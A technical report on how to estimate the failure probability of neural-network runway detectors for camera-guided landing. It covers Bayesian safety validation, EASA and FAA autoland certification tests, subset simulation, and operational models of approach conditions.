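# Testing aircraft runway-detection systems against a probability model of approach conditions

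## Landing by camera, and why its failures are hard to count

Vision-based landing uses images from an onboard camera to guide an aircraft to the runway, alone or alongside radio and satellite guidance. Airliners can already land automatically, but they depend on external signals, usually from the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of ground radio transmitters whose beams mark the approach path. Many smaller airports lack this equipment, and interference can degrade satellite navigation. A camera needs neither ILS nor satellite signals, but it needs software to find the runway in its images. In current designs that software is a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. Such a network will sometimes miss a runway in plain view. Before the aircraft enters service, its developer has to find out in which conditions that happens,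 and how often.

### From camera image to position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset of runway images for training and testing detectors, starts the approach segment 6,000 metres, or a little over three nautical miles, before the threshold, where the landing surface begins. The segment ends 280 metres before the threshold. The glide slope angle, between the descent path and the runway, is normally about 3 degrees. If an aircraft lined up with the runway aims at a point some 300 metres past the threshold, it is about 330 metres up when the segment starts and about 30 metres up when it ends. At 100 knots, it covers the segment in just under two minutes.

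The runway grows about twentyfold in the picture over those two minutes. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a format that Bougacha and colleagues use, a runway 45 metres across spans roughly seven pixels at the far end of the segment and about 140 at the near end. These widths come from geometry, not measurement. The aircraft then crosses the threshold, raises its nose to slow the descent, and touches down. By then the near corners of the runway are below the bottom of the picture, so a system that works from the corners needs other guidance for the last seconds.

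*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how each image is processed, using an example from Xwing, a San Francisco company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. A camera driver passes the image from the sensor to the runway detector. For each runway it finds, the detector outputs the pixel positions of the four corners, with an uncertainty. The pose estimator combines those corners with the camera's calibration to compute where the aircraft is relative to the runway and which way it is pointing. A tracker follows the corners from frame to frame, which steadies the position estimate. Finally, a health monitor checks that the detector's confidence is high enough, that this is the expected runway, that the four corners make geometric sense, and that the position has not suddenly jumped.

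Only the runway detector is learned; the other parts are conventional software. Bougacha and colleagues use a slightly different design, in which one stage draws a box around the runway, another finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a pose estimator follows. In either design, the steps after corner detection can be done without machine learning.

The detector does not move the controls. Besides using the health monitor, the aircraft can compare the position estimated from the camera with the positions from ILS and from satellite and inertial navigation. These checks are well suited to catching a wrong estimate, but a misdetection, where the runway is in view and the detector does not report it, gives them no estimate to check. The aircraft's systems may register that the estimate is missing, but if the camera was the backup for a jammed satellite signal, the aircraft still lacks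 the position it needed from the camera.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Airbus showed a system of this kind, the Vision Landing Application, at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June. Airbus (2026) says the system is meant to provide an additional, independent source of position, which could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment. The company calls it research and "far from commercial certification". The exhibit explained how computer vision could help with automated landings but, as the Spanish technology site Xataka noted, did not include an actual landing.

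Camera-based landing has been tested in flight, though. In Airbus's ATTOL project, which began in 2018, an A350-1000 taxied, took off and landed automatically using image recognition, according to Warwick's *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*. The Swiss company Daedalean worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on landing guidance for small aircraft, using the camera as a backup for GPS and other navigation aids. The FAA published the results in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). In flight tests, the system found runways both inside and outside its training set, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

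Certified emergency autoland is a separate product, though its name makes it easy to confuse with landing by camera. It takes over when the pilot can no longer fly. Dagouret (2026) reports in *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland* that the Embraer Phenom 300EV was certified with Garmin's version in August 2026. The Pilatus PC-12 PRO followed in September. Ryan (2026) writes in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that its system picks an airport and a route from weather, aircraft status and navigation data. Neither article mentions a camera or a learned runway detector.

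Regulators are only now starting to review safety-critical software that relies on machine learning. In late 2025 AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) were then reviewing Daedalean's PilotEye as a detector of other air traffic. Its makers had also planned landing guidance when they announced it, according to AVweb's *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA was still moving toward specific requirements for AI in September 2026. The press and company accounts reviewed for this report, up to early October 2026, describe no certified landing system that relies on a learned runway detector. This doesn't prove that none exists, but it is consistent with everything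 else known about the field.

### Testing from the outside

A developer could test the detector with white-box methods, which use knowledge of a system's internals. The strongest of these, formal verification, can either find a failure or prove that none exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that researchers have verified small neural networks this way by analysing their weights, the numbers set during training. Networks with millions of weights are generally too large for formal verification.

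Another obstacle, besides size, is that most of the available proofs concern small disturbances to individual pixels, as Durand and colleagues point out. These disturbances can represent sensor noise, but not a change in brightness or scale across the whole scene. Such changes occur on every approach, as the light shifts and the runway grows in the image.

Black-box validation leaves the network closed. The tester feeds it inputs and observes its outputs, and that is all. The same test then works on any network, whatever its architecture, which matters in a field where architectures change quickly. The price is that black-box testing cannot practically prove the absence of failures. If the tester looks hard and finds none, confidence goes up, but a failure may still sit somewhere between the points tested. (Gray-box methods, which use partial knowledge of the internals, lie in between.)

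Corso and colleagues define three tasks for this kind of testing. Write $x$ for a set of conditions, such as a glide slope angle and a distance to the runway. Let $f(x)=1$ if the detector fails in those conditions and $f(x)=0$ if it does not. Let $p(x)$ be the operational model, a probability distribution that describes how often each set of conditions should come up in service. The tasks are then:

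- Falsification: find any $x$ with $f(x)=1$.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all $x$ with $f(x)=1$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance of failure when conditions come from the operational model,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx .$$

The survey covers systems that act over time, so its $x$ is a sequence of disturbances. A runway detector processes one image at a time, so each test needs only a single view, which makes the problem much smaller.

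An invented example shows how the tasks differ. Suppose 90% of approaches follow the normal path in good light, 9% follow the normal path into a low sun, 0.99% follow a steep path in good light, and 0.01% follow a steep path into a low sun. If the detector fails on every steep approach and no others, its failure probability is 1%. A tester who happens to try a steep path into a low sun has completed the falsification task, but has learned only that the failure probability is at least 0.01%. The most likely failure is on a steep path in good light. This case accounts for 99% of failures and is worth fixing first.

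Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, argue that estimating the failure probability also gives the tester the other two results. To compute the integral, the tester has to work out where in the space of conditions the failures lie and how much probability falls there. Finding any failure completes falsification, and the most likely failure is the one found with the highest $p(x)$. The reverse doesn't hold, as the example shows, because a tester who has found one failure still knows little about how much of the space fails.

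However, an estimate provides the other two results only if it rests on failures the tester has observed. A tester who draws a thousand random approaches and sees no failure has a crude estimate of zero, but no example of a failure. Moss and colleagues take those two results from real runs of the detector, never from predictions. Even so, their "most-likely failure" is the most likely one the search found, and the search could have missed a more likely one.

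### Why flying alone does not settle a small probability

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to fly approaches and count the failures. Durand and colleagues use a notional requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000 approaches for the runway detector. How many approaches would it take to support a claim that the detector meets this requirement?

Let $p$ now stand for the chance of failure on one approach, and assume that the approaches are independent of each other. The chance of flying $n$ approaches without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record counts as evidence against any value of $p$ that would have made such a record unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the largest value that survives is the one for which

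$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/n$. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free approaches (29,956 without the approximation). With one failure, the required number rises to about 47,000.

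Flight-test programmes are far smaller than this. ATTOL made over 500 test flights, but about 450 of them gathered video, and only six tested autonomous flight, with five take-offs and landings each, according to I-Connect007's *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests*. Even if all of these roughly 30 landings were free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1 in 10.

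A developer could do better by recording ordinary flights instead of testing. In 2023, according to Durand and colleagues, Xwing's own cargo airline had 35 Cessna Caravans making more than 400 flights a week. If every aircraft had carried the camera and run the detector in the background while a pilot flew, the fleet would have logged 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. That is slow but feasible. It would have put nobody at extra risk, and the images would have been real rather than simulated.

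I would be wrong to treat that record as equivalent to 30,000 independent trials, however.

The same aircraft fly the same routes, and one hazy week affects many landings, so the record holds less information than the formula assumes. The record also applies to only one fixed network, so if the developers retrain the detector after a miss, the count starts again from zero. Ordinary flights mostly sample ordinary conditions, so an unusually steep approach might come up only a handful of times in the whole record. Flying such approaches on purpose would bring back the danger that recording ordinary flights avoids.

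Testing in a simulator removes the danger. But if the simulated approaches were drawn at random from everyday conditions, most would be easy, and the tester would still need tens of thousands of them to learn anything about a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Bayesian safety validation (BSV), which Moss and colleagues developed at Stanford and Xwing, chooses its tests more selectively. The tester first defines an operational model, a probability model of the approach conditions, which in their case are the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator renders the view for one set of conditions, and the tester records whether the detector missed the runway. The program then fits a surrogate model to the results so far. This is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts where the detector fails. An acquisition function scores candidate conditions using those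 predictions and the operational model to pick the next ones to simulate, and the loop repeats. After the planned number of simulations, the program evaluates the surrogate across the whole range of conditions, weights each predicted failure by its likelihood under the operational model, and divides the total by the summed weight of all the conditions. The result estimates the failure probability per view, the chance that the detector misses the runway in a single image drawn from the operational model.

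## How automatic landing is tested against a statistical model of wind

Regulators already certify conventional automatic landing partly on the basis of simulated tests that weight conditions by how often they occur. The developer simulates many landings, drawing the wind, turbulence and guidance errors from a statistical model, and works out how often the aircraft would touch down outside certain limits. The developer then checks the simulation against real landings.

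In Europe, the procedure is part of EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (Issue 2, 2022), which replaced a text from 2003. In July 2026, Issue 2 was still the latest issue listed in EASA's index, *CS-AWO All Weather Operations*.

The American counterpart, AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), is much more recent. The FAA issued it on 20 May 2026 and lists it as active. Together with a companion circular on operations, it cancels AC 120-28D and AC 120-29A, which previously contained these criteria. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules but is not binding. The FAA also accepts equivalent EASA criteria where the two agencies have agreed on them.

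### What goes into one simulated landing

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the part of CS-AWO that sets the test, lists the variables a developer has to take into account: the aircraft's configuration (such as its flap setting), centre of gravity and landing weight, the wind, the characteristics of the guidance signal, and the tolerances of the landing system's own equipment. The FAA adds approach speed, airport elevation, runway slope, runway condition and anything else that may affect performance.

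The FAA offers three wind models, A, B and C. In Model B, the easiest to follow, the simulation first draws a mean wind from curves based on about 2,000 landings by UK airlines around the world. The windiest 1% of that sample is only about 20 landings.

Wind slows down near the ground, an effect called wind shear. If $U$ is the mean wind at a height of 10 metres, Model B gives the wind at a height of $z$ metres as

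$$u(z) = U\,(0.57 + 0.43\log_{10} z).$$

At 10 metres the wind speed is $U$. At 1 metre it is $0.57U$, so a 20-knot headwind has dropped to about 11 knots. The aircraft loses airspeed, and therefore lift, just before touchdown unless the autopilot compensates.

The simulation then adds turbulence, as random gusts around the mean. The model specifies how much of the gusts' energy lies at each spatial frequency $\Omega$, which measures how quickly the wind changes along the flight path:

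$$\Phi(\Omega) = \frac{2\sigma^2 L}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\Omega^2L^2}.$$

For horizontal gusts, the typical strength $\sigma$ is $0.15U$, or 3 knots in a 20-knot wind. The length scale $L$ is 183 metres, and gusts that change over much shorter distances carry little of the energy.

The FAA also models guidance errors statistically, including those of GBAS, in which a ground station at the airport corrects satellite navigation. GBAS accuracy depends on where the satellites are in the sky, so the model draws a new error size for each simulated approach. For one class of service, the typical vertical error is around half a metre, with an upper limit of about 1.7 metres. The model also adds a sudden jump in the error at a random moment, to represent a satellite rising, setting or dropping out.

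After drawing these values, the computer solves the aircraft's equations of motion step by step as the autopilot responds to the wind and the guidance signal. It records where the wheels touch down, how hard, and at what bank angle, then draws new values and simulates the next landing. Estimating a probability from repeated random draws is called Monte Carlo simulation.

### The average test and the limit test

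EASA sets two probabilities for each way a landing can go wrong, one for the average test and one for the limit test. In the average test, every variable follows its distribution. In the limit test, the developer holds one variable at its most adverse value while the others still follow their distributions.

| Outcome | Average test | Limit test |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
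| Touchdown too far along the runway (beyond 823 m in the average test, 914 m in the limit test) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load on the aircraft above its structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine nacelle or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

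The limit test exists because an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a system lands well at most weights but badly at the heaviest weight the developer wants approved. If few flights land that heavy, the system could pass the average test even though every heavy landing would be much riskier. The limit test exposes the problem by holding the weight at its maximum. The developer can then improve the system or accept a lower weight limit.

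EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* doesn't allow developers to multiply the probabilities by the share of landings made automatically. The probabilities apply per automatic landing, and automatic landing has to be at least as safe as manual landing.

The FAA's average test is essentially the same as EASA's, with the same probabilities. Its 1-in-100,000 test is narrower, because it applies to errors in GBAS guidance. The developer has to consider any error that certain undetected faults (such as a satellite fault) could cause, while the other variables follow their distributions. The aircraft has to land within the limits often enough given that the fault has happened, however rare the fault is.

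### Working through the sideways limit

The limit on sideways error allows an outer wheel to land up to 21 metres from the centreline, which is 1.5 metres from the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. In the average test, the chance of landing beyond that limit may be at most 1 in a million. To show this by counting alone, a developer would need about 3 million simulated landings with none beyond the limit, by the $3/n$ rule from the previous section.

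If the centre of gravity is held at its worst permitted position, the allowed probability rises to 1 in 100,000. It would take about 300,000 landings without a failure to support that figure.

Wind gets its own rule. When the developer holds a wind variable at its worst value, EASA replaces the limit-test figure with the average-test figure "factored by the cumulative probability of reported wind", which the developer reads from a chart. The text does not spell out whether "factored" means multiplied or divided, but only division makes sense here. If $c$ is the chance of meeting a wind at least as strong as the limit, the allowed probability is then

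$$P_{\text{allowed}} = \frac{10^{-6}}{c}.$$

Suppose the developer wants approval for crosswinds up to 15 knots, and that 1% of landings (an illustrative figure, not a value from the chart) meet a crosswind at least that strong. The allowed probability at 15 knots is then $10^{-6}/0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. In 100 million landings, a million would meet the strong crosswind, and about 100 of those would end up beyond the limit. That is 1 in a million of all landings, the same as the average test allows. Multiplying $10^{-6}$ by 0.01 instead would give 1 in 100 million, so the system would have to perform a hundred times better in its worst wind than it does on average, whereas the limit test is looser than the average test everywhere else in the table.

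On this reading, the rule applies to the total risk across all landings, not to the risk on one windy day. If only 0.1% of landings took place in the limiting wind, the allowed risk in that wind would be 1 in 1,000.

### What the test flights are for

EASA notes that flight-test programmes have typically included about 100 landings. If all of them stay within the limits, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of a landing outside them, which is 30,000 times the 1 in a million allowed in the average test. Because 100 landings are too few to show that the system meets that requirement, the flights are used to show that the simulation behaves like the aircraft, so that regulators can trust the probability it produces.

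The FAA suggests checking the simulation by comparing simulated landings with recordings from the test flights. The developer can compare height, speed and sideways deviation moment by moment, as well as the spread of touchdown points.

The flights should reach the full wind limit used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. If crews don't encounter wind that strong, both agencies can accept at least four landings at 80% of the limit, or 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind. EASA also wants evidence that those landings had margin and matched the simulation, and that the simulated aircraft still has margin at the full limit.

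Both agencies also accept validated simulation in place of flights at high airports, where the thinner air changes how an aircraft lands. Flights at 5,000 feet, combined with simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but flights at 9,000 feet support approval only up to 10,000 feet. At 11,000 feet, simulation does not count toward approval.

### Reaching one in a million with fewer simulations

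Three million simulated landings take a lot of computation when each one runs a detailed model of the aircraft. In *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System*, Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016) used subset simulation to reduce the number. They tested an automatic landing system developed at the Technical University of Munich for a small aircraft, using a wind model based on CS-AWO.

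Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The Munich team studied several quantities, including the crab angle at touchdown, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. Too large an angle can damage the landing gear, and the team set the limit at 5 degrees.

The program starts with 500 random landings and finds the crab angle that the worst 10% exceed. It then makes small random changes to the conditions of those 50 landings and keeps only changes that leave the crab angle above that threshold. The rule for accepting changes also takes account of how likely the new conditions are, so the landings still follow the wind model within this more extreme group. Once it has 500 of them, the program finds the angle that the worst 10% of this group exceed, and so on. If $F_1$ is the event of passing the first threshold, $F_2$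 the second, and so on up to $F_m$, the probability of passing the last one is

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

Each factor is 0.1, so the probability of reaching the sixth threshold is $0.1^6$, or 1 in a million. Six groups of 500 make about 3,000 simulated landings. Mumm and colleagues put the standard error at about 35% of the estimate. Ordinary Monte Carlo simulation would need about $1/(10^{-6}\times 0.35^2)$, or 8 million landings, for the same precision.

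The system met the 5-degree limits on crab angle and bank angle. Crab angle had a 1-in-a-million chance of exceeding 2.5 degrees, and bank angle had the same chance of exceeding 3.6 degrees. However, the team limited the mean wind to 5 knots in either direction, far below the 15 knots of crosswind that regulators expect, and left stronger winds and uncertainty in the aircraft's aerodynamics for later work. I think the study is good evidence that the method is practical, but it provides very little evidence about how this system would land in a strong crosswind.

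*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) tested subset simulation on a problem with a known failure probability of $1.27\times10^{-10}$. Over 100 runs of roughly 30,000 samples each, the average estimate was $1.18\times10^{-10}$. Ordinary Monte Carlo with that many samples would almost certainly have returned zero. But the estimates from individual runs had a standard deviation of about 74% of the true value, so a single run could be well off.

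Later work from Munich reduces the computation further. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (Shi and Holzapfel, 2020) trains a surrogate model on samples close to failure and uses it to screen new candidates, which avoids many runs of the full flight model. BSV uses a surrogate for the same basic reason.

### What changes when the input is an image

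Much of this procedure, including the limit test, would work for a runway detector. For example, the tester could hold the glide slope angle at its steepest permitted value and let everything else vary.

Subset simulation is harder to apply to runway detection, because it needs a measurement that worsens gradually. A crab angle can grow from 2 degrees to 3 to 5, but a detector either reports the runway or misses it. The tester could use the detector's confidence score instead, though it may not fall steadily as conditions get closer to those that cause a miss.

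The bigger difficulty is that nobody has published an agreed model of what runways look like in service. The wind models are also partly conventional. For the same mean wind, vertical turbulence is about 40% weaker in the FAA's Model C than in Model A, a change that came out of simulator tests with pilots. But a developer can pick one of the three models and know the regulator will accept it.

CS-AWO comes closest to this problem in its rules for head-up displays, which project landing guidance into the pilot's view of the runway. For landings that use this guidance, EASA requires the developer to consider ambient light, runway lighting and variations in visibility. But for fog, EASA says only that the developer "may propose a fog model", which the agency then has to find acceptable. The developer of a camera system would have to propose distributions for fog and many other conditions, such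 as sun angle, snow and worn paint.

The current texts also assume that guidance comes from something other than a camera. EASA's section on automatic landing covers aircraft that use ILS, the microwave landing system or GBAS. The FAA leaves some room for a system that senses the runway's surface, lighting or markings, if the applicant can show that it is feasible. Its circular has a detailed error model for GBAS but none for a camera.

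Engineers have equations for how a gust changes the forces on a wing and how those forces move the aircraft, so it is reasonable to fly in 12 knots of crosswind and simulate 15. No comparable equation predicts how much extra haze would make a neural network stop detecting the runway. The developer can check rendered images against photographs from real flights, but four good approaches in light haze would be much weaker evidence of performance in thick haze than four good landings at 12 knots are of performance at 15.

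## Turning approach conditions into a probability distribution

Without a ready-made model like those for wind, the developer of a runway detector has to decide which conditions the detector must handle and how often each will occur in service.

Engineers call the set of permitted conditions the operational design domain, a term that comes from self-driving cars. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, quote EASA's definition of it as the operating conditions under which a learned component "is specifically designed to function as intended". They add that some engineers use the term for the conditions they would ideally expect, and others for the narrower set they can write down.

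The operational model adds how often each of those conditions occurs, so two operators can share a domain and still need different operational models. Suppose both operators use a detector that misses the runway on every approach steeper than 4 degrees, and both are approved for angles up to 5 degrees. If one flies 1 in 1,000 approaches that steeply and the other flies 1 in 10, the second will have a hundred times as many of these failures per approach.

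Durand and colleagues define the domain as an exhaustive list of conditions and "their expected proportions". It is more useful to keep the proportions separate from the domain, because the developer controls only the domain. The aircraft can refuse to use the camera outside its domain, but nobody can control how often evening haze occurs, and it may be more common than the model assumed.

### A worked domain: the LARD approach cone

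*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain for the open dataset of runway images that preceded LARD 2.0. It uses six parameters to describe a "generic landing approach cone" based on aeronautical standards. Three give the aircraft's position: its distance along the runway's axis, and its vertical and lateral angles as seen from the runway. The other three give its attitude: pitch (nose up or down), yaw (heading relative to the runway) and roll (bank). A view belongs to the cone if all six values lie within their ranges. Bougacha and colleagues revised the ranges for LARD 2.0.

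| Parameter | Original LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either side | Up to 24° either side, or 18.5° within 2,500 m |
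| Roll | Up to 10° either side | Up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, 15° from there to 2,500 m, 10° closer in |

Besides the cone, the domain defined by Ducoffe and colleagues requires clear daylight, no clouds or rain, a fully visible runway with the usual striped threshold markings, and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. Bougacha and colleagues dropped the single-runway condition because airports with two or more runways handle about 80% of commercial traffic, but they kept the good-weather conditions.

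Setting a separate range for each parameter allows combinations that no sensible approach would include. The aiming point is 300 metres past the threshold, so an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles from that point is already over the runway, less than 10 metres up. The original cone allows the aircraft to be banked 10 degrees there with its nose 8 degrees down. Bougacha and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the original cone produced unrealistic landings, which is why their roll and yaw limits depend on distance.

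They also label a band just outside the domain, where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. A runway in this band should still be recognisable, and a detector trained only inside the domain found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways there. A detector can therefore still work beyond the edge of its domain, which is where the developer has chosen to stop taking responsibility for its performance.

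The images in both datasets were generated from chosen distributions, but neither distribution models how often each condition occurs in operation. Ducoffe and colleagues added random noise around the centre of each range. Bougacha and colleagues drew values uniformly, taking ten views in each of three distance segments for every runway. Uniform sampling gives good coverage for training, but drawing approach angles between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees this way puts 35% of the images above 4 degrees. A tester who treated that share as an operational frequency would overestimate how common steep approaches are.

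### Operational profiles in software

Software engineers have used the same distinction since at least the early 1990s. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the idea of an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a user might give a program. They cite an older study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of normal use to show up. Spending a test budget on those bugs would help users very little.

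The argument needs some care in aviation because a profile records how often a condition occurs but not how much harm a failure would do under that condition. A bug that appears once in 5,000 years of use on one computer would appear about twice a year across 10,000 computers, which is far too often if it could destroy an aircraft.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the profile to neural networks. It measures reliability as the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, which is $P_{\text{fail}}$ with the profile as the operational model. It estimates the profile from data collected in operation. The error rate on an ordinary test set correctly estimates this probability only if the set represents the profile, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*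 (2021) points out.

Zhao and colleagues warn that training data usually fail this test because developers collect them in balanced proportions so that the network learns every category. The profile can also change after deployment.

For a camera, a profile over raw inputs would be a distribution over images. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel colour image contains about 3 million numbers, and nobody can write down how likely each combination is. BSV avoids this problem by putting the distribution over a few physical conditions.

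### The operational model in the BSV study

For a glide slope angle of $\alpha$ degrees and a distance to the runway of $d$ nautical miles, Moss and colleagues use the following model, apart from a constant that makes the total probability 1:

$$p(\alpha,d)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\alpha-3)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\times 1^2}\right),$$

for angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances up to 4 miles. The angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance follows the right-hand half of a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

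The mean of 3 degrees is the standard approach path, and the standard deviation is small because most aircraft stay close to it. About 95% of the views fall between 2 and 4 degrees. The limits of 1 and 7 are much wider than the model needs, since an angle above 5 has a probability of only about 1 in 32,000. The wide limits let the search use a simulator to test angles that would be dangerous to fly, which shows more of the region where the detector fails.

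The distribution chosen for distance is harder to justify. It puts about 68% of the views within 1 mile of the runway and fewer than 5% beyond 2 miles. Moss and colleagues explain that the aircraft is more likely to require a detection as it gets closer. The distribution would reflect how often views occur if the aircraft used the detector more often near the runway. But if the camera takes pictures at a steady rate and the aircraft flies at a steady speed, each mile produces the same number of pictures, so half of those from the last 4 miles come from beyond 2 miles. The model seems to mix how often a view occurs with how much it matters, which makes the resulting failure probability hard to interpret as a failure rate.

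The search starts at 0.1 miles, but about 8% of the model's probability lies closer than that. A calculation that covers only the search range therefore has to spread that 8% over the remaining distances.

All the probabilities are conditional on the aircraft being on approach. For most of a flight, no runway is in view and a misdetection can't happen, so including images from hours of cruise would dilute the failure probability.

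The model multiplies a term for the angle by a term for the distance, which treats the two as independent. A steep angle is then as likely at 3 miles as at half a mile. But an aircraft 15 metres above a 3-degree path is at 3.15 degrees when it is 3 miles from the aiming point and at 3.9 degrees when it is half a mile away. If pilots' errors in height don't shrink in proportion to distance, the spread of angles should widen as the aircraft gets closer, which the model doesn't allow for.

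The probability model also has to match the chosen domain. About 11% of the probability in this model lies outside the original LARD range of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. A developer who adopted that range would have to remove those views and multiply the probabilities of the rest by $1/0.89$ so that they total 1 again. The new failure probability would apply only to the 89% of views inside the range. In the others, the aircraft would have to operate without the camera.

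A two-condition model leaves out many others. Moss and colleagues list roll, time of day, weather and different airports as possible additions. The LARD cone adds pitch, yaw and lateral angle. Durand and colleagues also use only two conditions, which they say is for teaching and plotting, and they show samples of roll, elevation, location and time of day as examples of what a fuller model would contain. The simulator still needs a value for each missing condition, so a two-condition estimate describes the detector only at the values the tester set.

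The airport may matter most, because it affects several of the other conditions. Barratt, Kochenderfer and Boyd (2018) report that glide slopes range from about 3 to 5 degrees in *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data*. At an airport with a 5-degree path, about half of all views would be steeper than 5 degrees, even if such views are rare in a model centred on 3 degrees.

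### Learning the distribution from flight records

Moss and colleagues say that developers could learn both distributions from historical flight data. The testing of collision avoidance systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend, provides a good precedent. Testers simulate many close encounters, drawn from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers have built these encounter models from radar data since the 1980s. The models made before ACAS X, the newest generation of the system, was developed used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The tracks contained almost 400,000 encounters, according to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019).

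The modellers find the encounters in the radar tracks and extract variables such as altitude and speed. They then fit a joint distribution, which describes how the variables occur together. Aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude, for example, so a model that sampled altitude and speed independently would generate encounters that rarely happen.

Estimating a joint distribution as a single table takes a lot of data. Six variables with ten values each have a million combinations, more than the number of recorded encounters. The modellers use Bayesian networks, which store the probabilities of each variable given only the few others it directly depends on. If each of the six depends on at most two others, the tables need no more than 6,000 entries in total. One network generates the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and another generates their movements from one moment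 to the next.

A network for runway detection could work in much the same way. It might draw the airport and the date first, then the time of day and the weather given those, and finally the angle given the airport and the weather. Steep paths would then appear at the airports that have them, and snow in winter.

Barratt and colleagues built a model of landings from six months of FAA radar tracks from New York, Central Florida and Southern California, keeping only positions within about 5 nautical miles of an airport and below 3,000 feet. Their program smooths the tracks, makes them all the same length and groups similar ones. This recovers the airport's approach procedures without being given them. For each group, the program calculates an average track and how deviations from it vary together. For example, an aircraft that is high at one moment tends to be high at the next. To generate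 a realistic new track, the program picks a group with probability proportional to its size, then samples a track using that group's average and pattern of deviations.

To get an operational model from such a track, the tester uses the aircraft's height and the runway's position to calculate the distance and angle at each moment. Bougacha and colleagues' image generator can also take recorded trajectories directly, including those from ADS-B, the signals in which aircraft broadcast their position. The tester should count approaches rather than images when judging how much data there is. Xwing's test set of 3,488 real photographs came from only nine flights.

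Other researchers have used flight data to learn the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, published a method in January 2026 at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped score $a_i(x)$, which is 1 at $x_i$ and falls towards 0 further away. The program combines the scores as

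$$a(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-a_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a new condition belongs to the domain if $a(x)$ is above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using records held back from the fitting, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them. The result can follow curved boundaries and gaps that separate ranges would miss.

The program merges repeated records of the same condition before it draws the boundary, so a condition recorded 10,000 times has the same effect on the domain as one recorded once. It keeps the number of visits only as evidence of coverage. This method therefore doesn't produce an operational model, which would need those counts.

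### What the records leave out

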